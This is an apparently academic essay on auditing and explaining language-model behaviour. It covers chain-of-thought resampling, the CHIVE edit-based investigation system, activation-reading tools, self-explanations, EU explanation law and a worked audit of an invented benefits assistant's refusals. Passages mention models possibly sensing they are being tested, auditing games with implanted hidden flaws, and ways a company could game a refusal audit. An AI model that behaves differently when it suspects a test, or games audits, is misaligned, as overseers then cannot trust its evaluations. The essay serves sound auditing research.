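Fixing the chain reduced the average standard deviation in all four models, and for GPT-OSS-20B it removed nearly all of the variation. But these averages can exaggerate the effect of the chain. Suppose the chain has no influence, and a prompt has 25 responses, five from each of five chains. If one response scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation of all 25 is about 0.20. Four of the chains have a standard deviation of 0 and the fifth has 0.4, so the average within chains is 0.08. The spread seems to fall by 60 percent because of one response. If we use variances instead, only a sixth of the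 variation lies between chains, which is what chance alone would produce on average.

Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and the chain has no influence. All five responses to a chain would then agree with probability 1/16, and this would happen for all five chains about once in a million prompts ($16^5$). Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts close to this pattern for each of two models. Outcomes on these prompts varied widely overall but almost never within a chain, so they clearly depended on which chain the model wrote.

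Low variation in a model's responses to a prompt doesn't show that the outcome was settled before the reasoning began. Even if the model always refuses, the decision may still take place in the chain of thought, with every chain reaching the same conclusion.

### Early and gradual decisions

Yamaguchi and colleagues used sentence resampling, with ten completions from each position, to find where in the chain the outcome is decided. They tested DeepSeek Llama 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on only 32 selected high-variance prompts per model. For DeepSeek Llama 8B, the variation in outcomes dropped sharply near the start of the chain, often after the first sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually.

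The 32 prompts were selected because their outcome varied between chains but hardly at all within one. The variation therefore had to be high at the start of a chain and low at the end, and only the shape of the decline is a finding. These prompts are about 1.3 percent of the 2,446 in the variance comparison, so the result may not apply to prompts that a model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers.

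The contrast between the models has several possible causes. DeepSeek Llama 8B is a distilled model, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's outputs. GPT-OSS-20B learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and its training included reasoning about safety policies. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce text that looks like deliberation without serving the same purpose. But they acknowledge that the models also differ in size, so the study can't isolate the effect of training. They also chose the prompts separately for each model, so the two results come from different sets.

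A gradual average doesn't mean that each decision was gradual. If one chain settles the outcome at its fifth sentence and another at its fiftieth, their average declines more smoothly than either chain does. Yamaguchi and colleagues also plot individual chains for three prompts per model, and those from GPT-OSS-20B appear to change gradually. But with only ten completions per position, a refusal rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which makes it hard to distinguish a slow change from a few moderate jumps.

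## Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour

Suppose a prompt search finds that the word "lisinopril" makes the pharmacy chatbot refuse, but the chatbot says it refused because it never gives medical advice. Nobody can look up the true cause, but the two explanations predict different behaviour. A customer who asks about ibuprofen without mentioning lisinopril should get an answer if the drug's name is the cause, but a refusal if the chatbot follows a rule against medical advice.

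*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes a test called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then guesses what the model would do with a changed input. A good explanation lets the reader make such guesses for many inputs, and the guesses are right. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim and gives the explanation "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

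An explanation can narrow the outputs a reader expects, for example from all summaries of a news story to those that mention the opening ceremony. The reader then predicts the output's category under an outcome map, because no explanation lets them predict a long text word for word.

A correct guess doesn't prove that the explanation helped, since the reader might have guessed correctly without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore have the reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and call the result the normalized simulatability gain:

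$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If readers are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the NSG is $0.09/0.30$, or 30 percent. A negative value means the explanation misled them.

The result also depends on which changed inputs the investigator picks. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model concludes that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. A reader can't predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill without knowing what weight it would give the bill. A wrong guess would therefore reveal little about the explanation.

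### Finding unexpected behaviour and experimenting on it

Many earlier tests planted a hint in the prompt, so the researchers knew the likely cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviours whose causes nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four stages:

1. **Sample.** Run the model under study 30 times on each prompt. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
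2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
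4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the agent can't switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30, a drop of 83 percentage points with a margin of about ±14.

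| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Renamed "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| Renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Renamed "a" and "min" | 17% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Request to find bugs added | 43% |
| Comment added on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

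The agent concluded that Gemma makes errors when a pair of names implies an upper and a lower limit. This conclusion is more useful than a list of words whose removal fixes the error, because it also applies to untested names. For instance, it suggests that "highest" and "lowest" would cause errors but "scale" and "shift" would not.

The agent's report is less convincing when it rejects the idea that Gemma avoids mentioning bugs to stay helpful. Its reason is that Gemma still made the error 43 percent of the time when asked to find bugs, but that request halved the error rate. Perhaps the request just made Gemma check the code more carefully, but the experiment doesn't rule out the helpfulness explanation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured rates as ground truth.

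From each investigation they take up to two true and two false claims. Each claim is that a certain edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard claims in between, which excludes moderate effects such as a refusal rate falling from 70 to 40 percent. The false claims involve edits that the agent had thought worth testing, so a predictor can't rule them out as obviously implausible.

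The gap between 15 and 50 points allows for sampling noise. With 30 responses per prompt, a measured drop from 75 to 25 percent has a margin of ±22 points, so the real drop is probably at least 28 points. The false labels are less certain, because when the measured drop is from 50 to 35 percent, the real drop could be about 40 points. Karvonen and colleagues also had an agent redo each edit from its description, because the same description can lead to different edits and some behaviours depend on the exact wording. They kept only the claims that reproduced, roughly 90 percent.

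An investigation for the evaluation data cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study. A full run over 4,714 prompts cost about $3,300. Using Qwen3.5 397B instead of Opus as the investigator reduced the cost per investigation to less than a tenth.

### Do tools that read activations help?

While a language model processes a text, it represents each token internally as lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading Gemma's activations helps someone predict the result of a prompt edit. They tried three tools:

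- A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features from a learned list, each with a short description.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of an activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train their autoencoder as a pair of models. One model turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the other tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. Training minimizes the average squared error of the rebuilt version:

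$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A text from which the second model can rebuild the activation should contain much of the same information. But nothing in the formula requires the text to be true. The descriptions often include false details about the prompt, such as quotations that don't appear in it, though they describe its general theme more accurately.

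A predictor model read Gemma's prompt and response along with one of the claims, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could call one of the tools up to five times. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
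|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same when Qwen3 8B was the model under study. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings.

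To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two in only 3 cases. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of the true claims but also for 30 percent of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the transcript.

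Some descriptions were misleading. In one case a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one. With these descriptions, the predictor's probability that the default mattered fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

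Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the failure. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case investigators would have to study the model's weights or circuits. Current tools may fail to extract information that the activations do contain. Or the predictors may need a better way to use the tools.

The test allowed the predictors only to read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result was to be predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did change activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse, converted the text back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's state. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The null result therefore doesn't show that the tools are useless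 in experiments.

### Why the tools do better on implanted behaviour

The same kinds of tools had succeeded in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and then have an agent look for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with the natural-language autoencoder were better than agents without it at finding the root cause of one such model's misbehaviour.

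Karvonen and colleagues think the way researchers implant the flaw makes it easier to find. Narrow training tends to leave unusual content in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation. That strategy wouldn't work for randomNum, because the names "max" and "min" are already visible and the investigator is missing the connection between them and the error.

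A tool might still help by suggesting a cause that nobody had considered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using theirs this way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had settled on the user's supposed native language well before it replied. So the researchers looked for training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses, and found some.

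Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom worked on the autoencoder, doubt that it was needed. They described four of the published cases to two older Opus models without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses. The right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every case. But the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

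Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards work with more immediate uses in safety. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The CHIVE result doesn't count against such monitors, because a monitor only has to detect activations that suggest, for example, cheating, without establishing what in the prompt led to it. But Lindsey also hopes that interpretability can show which contextual factors drove a model's decisions, and the tools didn't help to answer a similar question.

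### Asking the model

It is easier to get explanations from the model itself. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on yes-or-no questions based on tables of data, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each changed input was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. Five models, including some of the 18, predicted the tested models' answers.

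Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11 to 37 percent). But for 5 to 15 percent of the questions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would hit four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

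Each model answered each question only once, so some wrong predictions reflect chance variation in the answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this variation instead of relying on single runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of chance for two models. A predictor that always knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78 percent, while the explanations achieved 36 percent, so chance accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

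They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This lowered the NSG by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Most of the benefit didn't depend on such access, though. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 31.7 percent with other models' explanations and 35.9 percent with their own. The remaining advantage might not require introspection either. A model that has learned to associate cholesterol with heart disease would probably both rely on cholesterol and mention it in its explanation, even if it had no information about how it reached that particular answer.

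Self-explanations did worse on the behaviours that CHIVE found. Five predictors did no better with self-explanations from Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B than they did by reading the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task, because a patient record has a handful of features that could matter, whereas almost any phrase in a long prompt might cause an odd response.

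The text that a model writes before its answer can also give the wrong reason. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning turned on, was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

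### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues then used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model its own response and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. On new investigations, both Qwen models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts but had no special training.

The training also carried over to planted hints like those used in chain-of-thought experiments. In one test, users described a personal conflict and gave their opinion on who was to blame. Before training, Qwen3 8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 percent of those where it hadn't.

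Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific edits and their effects and were often wrong.

To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen's behaviour, and then did the same with data about Llama's. If either model could use inside information, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Neither did, so the models seem to have learned about themselves much as an outsider would.

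This conflicts with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which found privileged access with the same two models and planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. One possibility they suggest is that a model can use inside information only after it has learned its general habits, which takes more data when the behaviours are so varied.

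### Having the model write the edit

A model can also explain a decision by rewriting the input so that its own answer would change. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked such explanations by giving the rewritten input back to the model. They found that the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation, and concluded that self-explanations should not be trusted in general.

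In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with ten Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models were much better at changing their own answers, with the share of successful edits rising by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

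A model may not need much self-knowledge to edit an input so that its own answer changes. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review will probably change the model's classification, but it would probably change any other competent classifier's too. Larger models also understand reviews better, which could explain much of their greater success. A fairer test of self-knowledge would compare how often a model's own edits change its answer with how often another model's edits change it.

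The prompt can also make the edits look better than they are. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. An auditor who judged the explanations by reading them would have preferred the less accurate ones.

Small edits are important because an edit that replaces most of the text doesn't show which part mattered. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models usually changed their own answers but altered far more of the input than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible edit, the models tended to edit too little to change the answer. The more positive findings of 2026 come from a different test, in which a predictor only has to get some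 useful information from an explanation. A model's explanation can pass that test even if the model can't tell where its own answer would change.

### When there is no cause a reader could state

Karvonen and colleagues removed many of CHIVE's findings before testing the tools. A language model rated how concrete each proposed cause was, and this filter alone removed between a third and two thirds of the claims. They wanted to exclude cases such as a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. They accept that someone may eventually explain such effects, but they don't expect a reader to be able to predict them from anything people can currently put into words.

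Suppose a model names the character Sarah in 27 of 30 stories when the prompt is "Write a story", and Anna in 26 of 30 when it is "Write me a story". Adding "me" caused the change, and that claim passes an experimental test. But it fails as an explanation because it covers only this one comparison and doesn't help anyone predict the name after "Please write a story".

A less specific question may have a better answer. The language and setting of the prompt might explain why the character has a common English name, however the prompt is worded. But there may be no useful explanation of why the name was Sarah rather than Anna.

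The tools also gave no advantage on the full set of claims, so the filters didn't produce the null result. Effects with vague causes were still partly predictable. On the claims with the least concrete causes, the trained Qwen3 8B had an AUROC of 0.848, slightly above Opus 4.8's 0.822. A model can apparently learn from thousands of examples which behaviours are easily disturbed, even when nobody can explain why.

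Karvonen and colleagues also report that more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. From the same prompts, 1,497 claims remained after all the filters for Qwen3 8B and 1,076 for Qwen3.5 397B. If this pattern continues, explanations that a reader can state and check may become harder to find as models improve.

### Causes that a prompt edit cannot reveal

CHIVE can establish a cause only if editing the prompt can change it. In one investigation, a model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. The edits therefore show that the request for MATLAB matters, but not why the model associates MATLAB with sine waves. That association presumably comes from its training data.

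One of the prompts that produced an unexpected Russian reply mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne". Editing the prompt could therefore rule out an obvious cue, but it could not have uncovered the faulty training examples.

It is even harder to test whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. An investigator can make the scenario more realistic, but that changes other things the model might respond to. When Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer in one of Anthropic's test scenarios, its written reasoning didn't mention any suspicion, but the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions referred to the situation as a "constructed scenario". Across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the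 tests more realistic. This evidence is indirect because nobody can observe what the model believed.

Anyone who can run a model can test the effect of a prompt edit, so Karvonen and colleagues present their evaluation as a stand-in for questions that no such experiment can settle. They regard the tools' failure on it as a bad sign for those harder questions. But a model's suspicion that appears nowhere in the prompt is more like the secret word in an auditing game than the parameter names in randomNum. The tools could therefore be better at detecting such a suspicion than at predicting the effect of an edit, though detecting it would not show that it caused the behaviour.

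## What each method lets an auditor conclude

An auditor may need to explain one decision to the person it affected, investigate an incident, or estimate how often a system misbehaves. Someone who has lost a benefit wants to know why and how to challenge the decision. An incident investigator wants to know what happened in a particular run and what would have prevented it. The rate of misbehaviour depends on a whole population of prompts, so even a perfect explanation of one run is almost no help in estimating it.

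### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, bases on the system's output. The decision must have legal effects on a person, or affect them about as significantly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, that person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies to the systems in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and essential services, but not to those for critical infrastructure.

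Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. An amending regulation postponed some parts of the Act, including Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 may still be hard to use before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. On its wording, this exemption covers everything in the Act except the prohibited practices, so these systems would also be exempt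 from Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that the exemption encourages companies to release systems before the deadline.

The company that supplies a system, called the provider, can also decide for itself that a system in an Annex III area isn't high-risk. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) lists the permitted grounds, which include that the system only does a narrow procedural task or prepares for someone else's assessment. The provider must still register the system, but EDRi points out that the public entry no longer has to give the reasons for the exemption.

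The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which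 decides how much the customer can see.

It isn't clear how the Court's ruling on credit scores applies to text generators. The effect of different data could mean a change in how often an outcome occurs, or the change in a particular output when the random noise is kept the same. The Court had no reason to choose between these in a credit scoring case. But the words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation has to be true as well as plausible, so a deployer that passed on the model's own explanation without testing it would be taking a risk.

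The judgment requires an explanation that lets the person understand and challenge the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations must also let people challenge decisions effectively. According to Kowalski, a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

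### What access each method needs

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can still measure rates and search for causes in the prompt. Other methods require token probabilities, the ability to make the model continue a partial output, the random draws, or the model's internals. The call counts in this table are rough and assume a prompt of about 100 words and fairly large effects.

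| Method | Question it answers | Access | Calls to the model | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between two tokens | Which input words favoured this token over that one? | Token probabilities, or internals for gradients | About 100 | Why the whole reply was a refusal |
| Scoring a stored reply | Which passages of the input made this text likely? | Token probabilities for a supplied text | 10–50 | What the model would have written instead |
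| Repeated sampling | How often does this prompt lead to a refusal? | Queries | 100 | Why it does, or how often other prompts do |
| Two-sample test | Did an edit change the replies? | Queries | 60–200 per edit | That an edit had no effect, if the result isn't significant |
| Prompt search | Which edits make the behaviour rarer? | Queries | 500 or more | That there are no other causes |
| Resampling along a reply | Where did the outcome become likely? | Continuation from a partial output | 500–10,000 | Why the model was inclined towards it |
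| Same-noise replay | What would this run have produced after a change? | Random draws and control of the sampler | 1, plus several checks | An answer that holds for every sampler |
| Testing the model's own explanation | Does the explanation predict what the model does? | Queries | 30–100 per prediction | That the model reached its answer that way |
| Reading activations | What information is present inside the model? | Internals | A few | That this information caused the output |

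Methods that sample new replies need a label for each reply, so using a language model to assign the labels roughly doubles the number of model calls.

Access can vary by provider and by model, so an auditor should check it before planning a study. If the provider hides the chain of thought, an outside auditor can't resample from its sentences. A summary can't replace it, because the model produced its answer after the original text and might continue differently from the summary. If the provider withdraws a model version, an auditor can still count and relabel stored replies but can't draw new ones. The replacement is a different model, even if the product name is the same, so its refusal rate may differ from the old version's.

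Article 86 can therefore require a deployer to explain more than its access allows it to find out. An organisation that rents a model may have no more access than any other customer. In that case, it could search the prompt for causes but could not replay a run.

Regulators can obtain more. Under the amended EU AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the largest AI providers, can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. It can also appoint outside auditors. These powers apply mainly where one company developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities generally handle other cases.

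### Auditing one refusal

Suppose a city's benefits office runs an assistant on a commercial model. A claimant writes, "I get housing benefit and my brother is staying for a month. Do I have to report it?" The question is harmless and the office's leaflet answers it, but the assistant refuses to answer in 7 of 10 runs. The office's hidden instructions to the model include "Do not advise on individual cases." The results below are also invented.

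After ten runs, the Wilson interval for the true refusal rate is 40 to 89 percent. The auditor runs the same prompt 100 more times and gets 68 refusals, which narrows the interval to 58 to 76 percent. This is enough to establish that the assistant usually refuses this question.

The office may also want to know how often the assistant refuses harmless benefits questions in general. For that, asking many questions once is better than asking a few questions many times. If the auditor takes a random sample of $Q$ questions and runs each one $r$ times, the variance of the estimated rate is

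$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Qr}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the questions' true refusal rates, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs per question shrink only the second term. Suppose a fifth of harmless questions have a refusal rate of 70 percent and the rest have a rate of zero, so the overall rate is 14 percent. Then $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.078 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.042, and the same 300 calls can give very different precision:

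| How the auditor spends 300 calls | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 300 questions, once each | 2.0 points |
| 30 questions, 10 times each | 5.2 points |
| 3 questions, 100 times each | 16.2 points |

The auditor edits the prompt to find out what makes a refusal likely. Goethals and colleagues suggest that in commercial systems, the units to edit could include sections of company policy or personal data. Here the auditor tries deleting or rewording the hidden instruction, the name of the benefit, the mention of the brother, the length of the stay, and the phrase "Do I have to".

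With five edits to test, each one needs more runs. Rauba and colleagues give a formula for how the sample should grow with the number of edits, $m$. The standard version for comparing two rates, $p$ and $p'$, is

$$k = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2m} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p(1-p)+p'(1-p')\big]}{(p-p')^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of runs per prompt, $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of any false alarm, and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing a real effect. The symbol $z_a$ stands for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $a$. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\beta$ at 0.2, detecting a drop from 70 to 40 percent takes 40 runs per prompt for one edit and 59 for five.

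The auditor therefore runs the original and the five edited prompts 60 times each. Only deleting the hidden instruction has a clear effect. In 100 new runs of each version, the model refuses 70 times with the instruction and 21 times without it. The search and the confirmation take 560 calls in total.

The claimant may ask whether they would have got an answer on that occasion without the instruction. The auditor doesn't have the random draws, but can use the two refusal rates to calculate a minimum probability. Out of every 100 runs, 70 refuse with the instruction and 21 without it. Even if all 21 are among the 70, the other 49 would not have refused without the instruction, which is at least 70 percent of the refusals. Sampling error could lower this minimum to about 55 percent, which is still above half. The calculation holds for any sampler, so the auditor can tell the claimant that the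 instruction probably made the difference, but not that the answer would have been correct.

An engineer might want to know where a reply turned into a refusal. The model told a claimant, "Thanks for asking. Your case depends on details I can't check, so please call the office." The auditor cuts this reply off after every second word, which gives seven positions before the end, and has the model finish it 60 times from each. The refusal rate jumps between "for" and "Your". The auditor then draws 100 continuations from each of three starting points. The model refuses in 70 percent of those that start just before "Your", 97 percent of those that start just after it, and 8 percent of those that start after "You" is put in its place. After "You", the model usually writes something like "must tell us if anyone moves in".

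| Question | Answer | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the assistant refuse this question? | 58 to 76 percent of the time | 100 |
| How often does it refuse harmless benefits questions? | About 14 percent of the time, ±4 points | 300 |
| What in the prompt makes a refusal likely? | The hidden instruction | 560 |
| Where did this reply turn into a refusal? | At "Your" | 720 |

These answers are compatible. The instruction made a refusal likely before the model had written anything, and in this run the refusal became nearly certain at "Your". Deleting the instruction probably makes the model less likely to continue with "Your". An auditor with access to token probabilities could check this with one call per prompt. The refusal rates of about 70 percent on this question and 14 percent overall are also consistent, because the assistant answers most other questions.

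The claimant could use the finding about the instruction in a complaint, but learning that the refusal began at "Your" wouldn't help them. Article 86 probably wouldn't apply to this refusal, because declining to answer a question isn't a decision on the claim. The article could apply if the office relied on the model's output to stop the benefit.

### How an audited company could choose a favourable comparison

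The benefits office could make its assistant look better without falsifying any data. Suppose the first 100 replies divide as follows:

| Type of reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Refuses and offers nothing else | 41 |
| Refuses and gives the office's phone number | 27 |
| States the general rule but doesn't apply it to the claimant | 12 |
| Answers the question | 20 |

The refusal rate is 41 percent if the office tells the judge to count only replies that refuse and offer nothing else, and 80 percent if it tells the judge to count every reply that doesn't answer the question. The audit's figure for the same replies is 68 percent.

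The office can also change its conclusion by choosing a different threshold. Deleting the hidden instruction lowers the refusal rate to 21 percent, so the instruction counts as an explanation if the rate has to fall below 25 percent. With a threshold of 20 percent, the office can report that no single edit explains the refusals.

The office could also choose a convenient foil. It could explain why the assistant refused rather than giving wrong advice, by saying that the instruction protects claimants from errors. That may be true, but the claimant wanted to know why the assistant refused rather than giving the answer in the leaflet.

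Small samples can help the office in two ways. If the true refusal rate is 70 percent and the office runs ten batches of ten, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one batch contains five refusals or fewer, and the office could publish only that batch. If it wants to show that the instruction has no effect, it can run each version of the prompt just ten times. Even if the instruction raised the refusal rate by 30 points, a standard test would miss the effect about 70 percent of the time. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries could use the logic of their test to evade detection, though they consider this extremely unlikely. A company that audits itself could evade detection more simply if it can choose the sample size.

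The office could prevent much of this by giving the regulator a written plan before the first run that states the foil, the outcome map, the judge, the threshold, the prompts and the number of runs. The plan would stop the office from picking whichever version gave the best result, provided that someone compares the published results with it. But the office could still write a lenient definition of refusal into the plan.

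Fresh samples expose lucky results, such as the best batch out of ten, but they don't correct a biased judge. If the office publishes its prompts and replies, outsiders can apply a different definition of refusal without making new calls. But once the prompts are public, the office could tune its assistant to answer those questions, so the auditor should keep some of them secret until the test is over.

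No foil or threshold suits every audit, because explanations can serve many purposes. Goethals and colleagues list several, including debugging, finding hidden bias and meeting legal requirements. An auditor can still fix everything in advance if the plan states the purpose and justifies the other choices by it. If the purpose is to help the claimant challenge the refusal, the claimant should be able to name the foil, and "because it might have given wrong advice" wouldn't be a sufficient explanation. If more than one definition of refusal fits the purpose, the office can report the rate for each.

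The purpose also determines what to vary. The Court of Justice suggested telling people how different personal data would have changed the result. An auditor who varied only the claimant's data would find that the brother and the length of the stay made little difference. This would be useful evidence that the assistant doesn't treat claimants differently because of those details, but it would be a misleading explanation of the refusal because it would leave out the office's own instruction. The Court's broader requirement to describe the procedure and principles actually applied seems to cover that instruction.

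### What to record for a later explanation

A claimant may complain months after the conversation, and an auditor can then use only what the office and the provider have kept.

| Record | What the auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and any documents the system retrieved | Rerun the case or test an edit |
| The exact reply and the chain of thought | Relabel the outcome or resample from points inside the text |
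| The model version, and continued access to it | Draw new samples from the same model |
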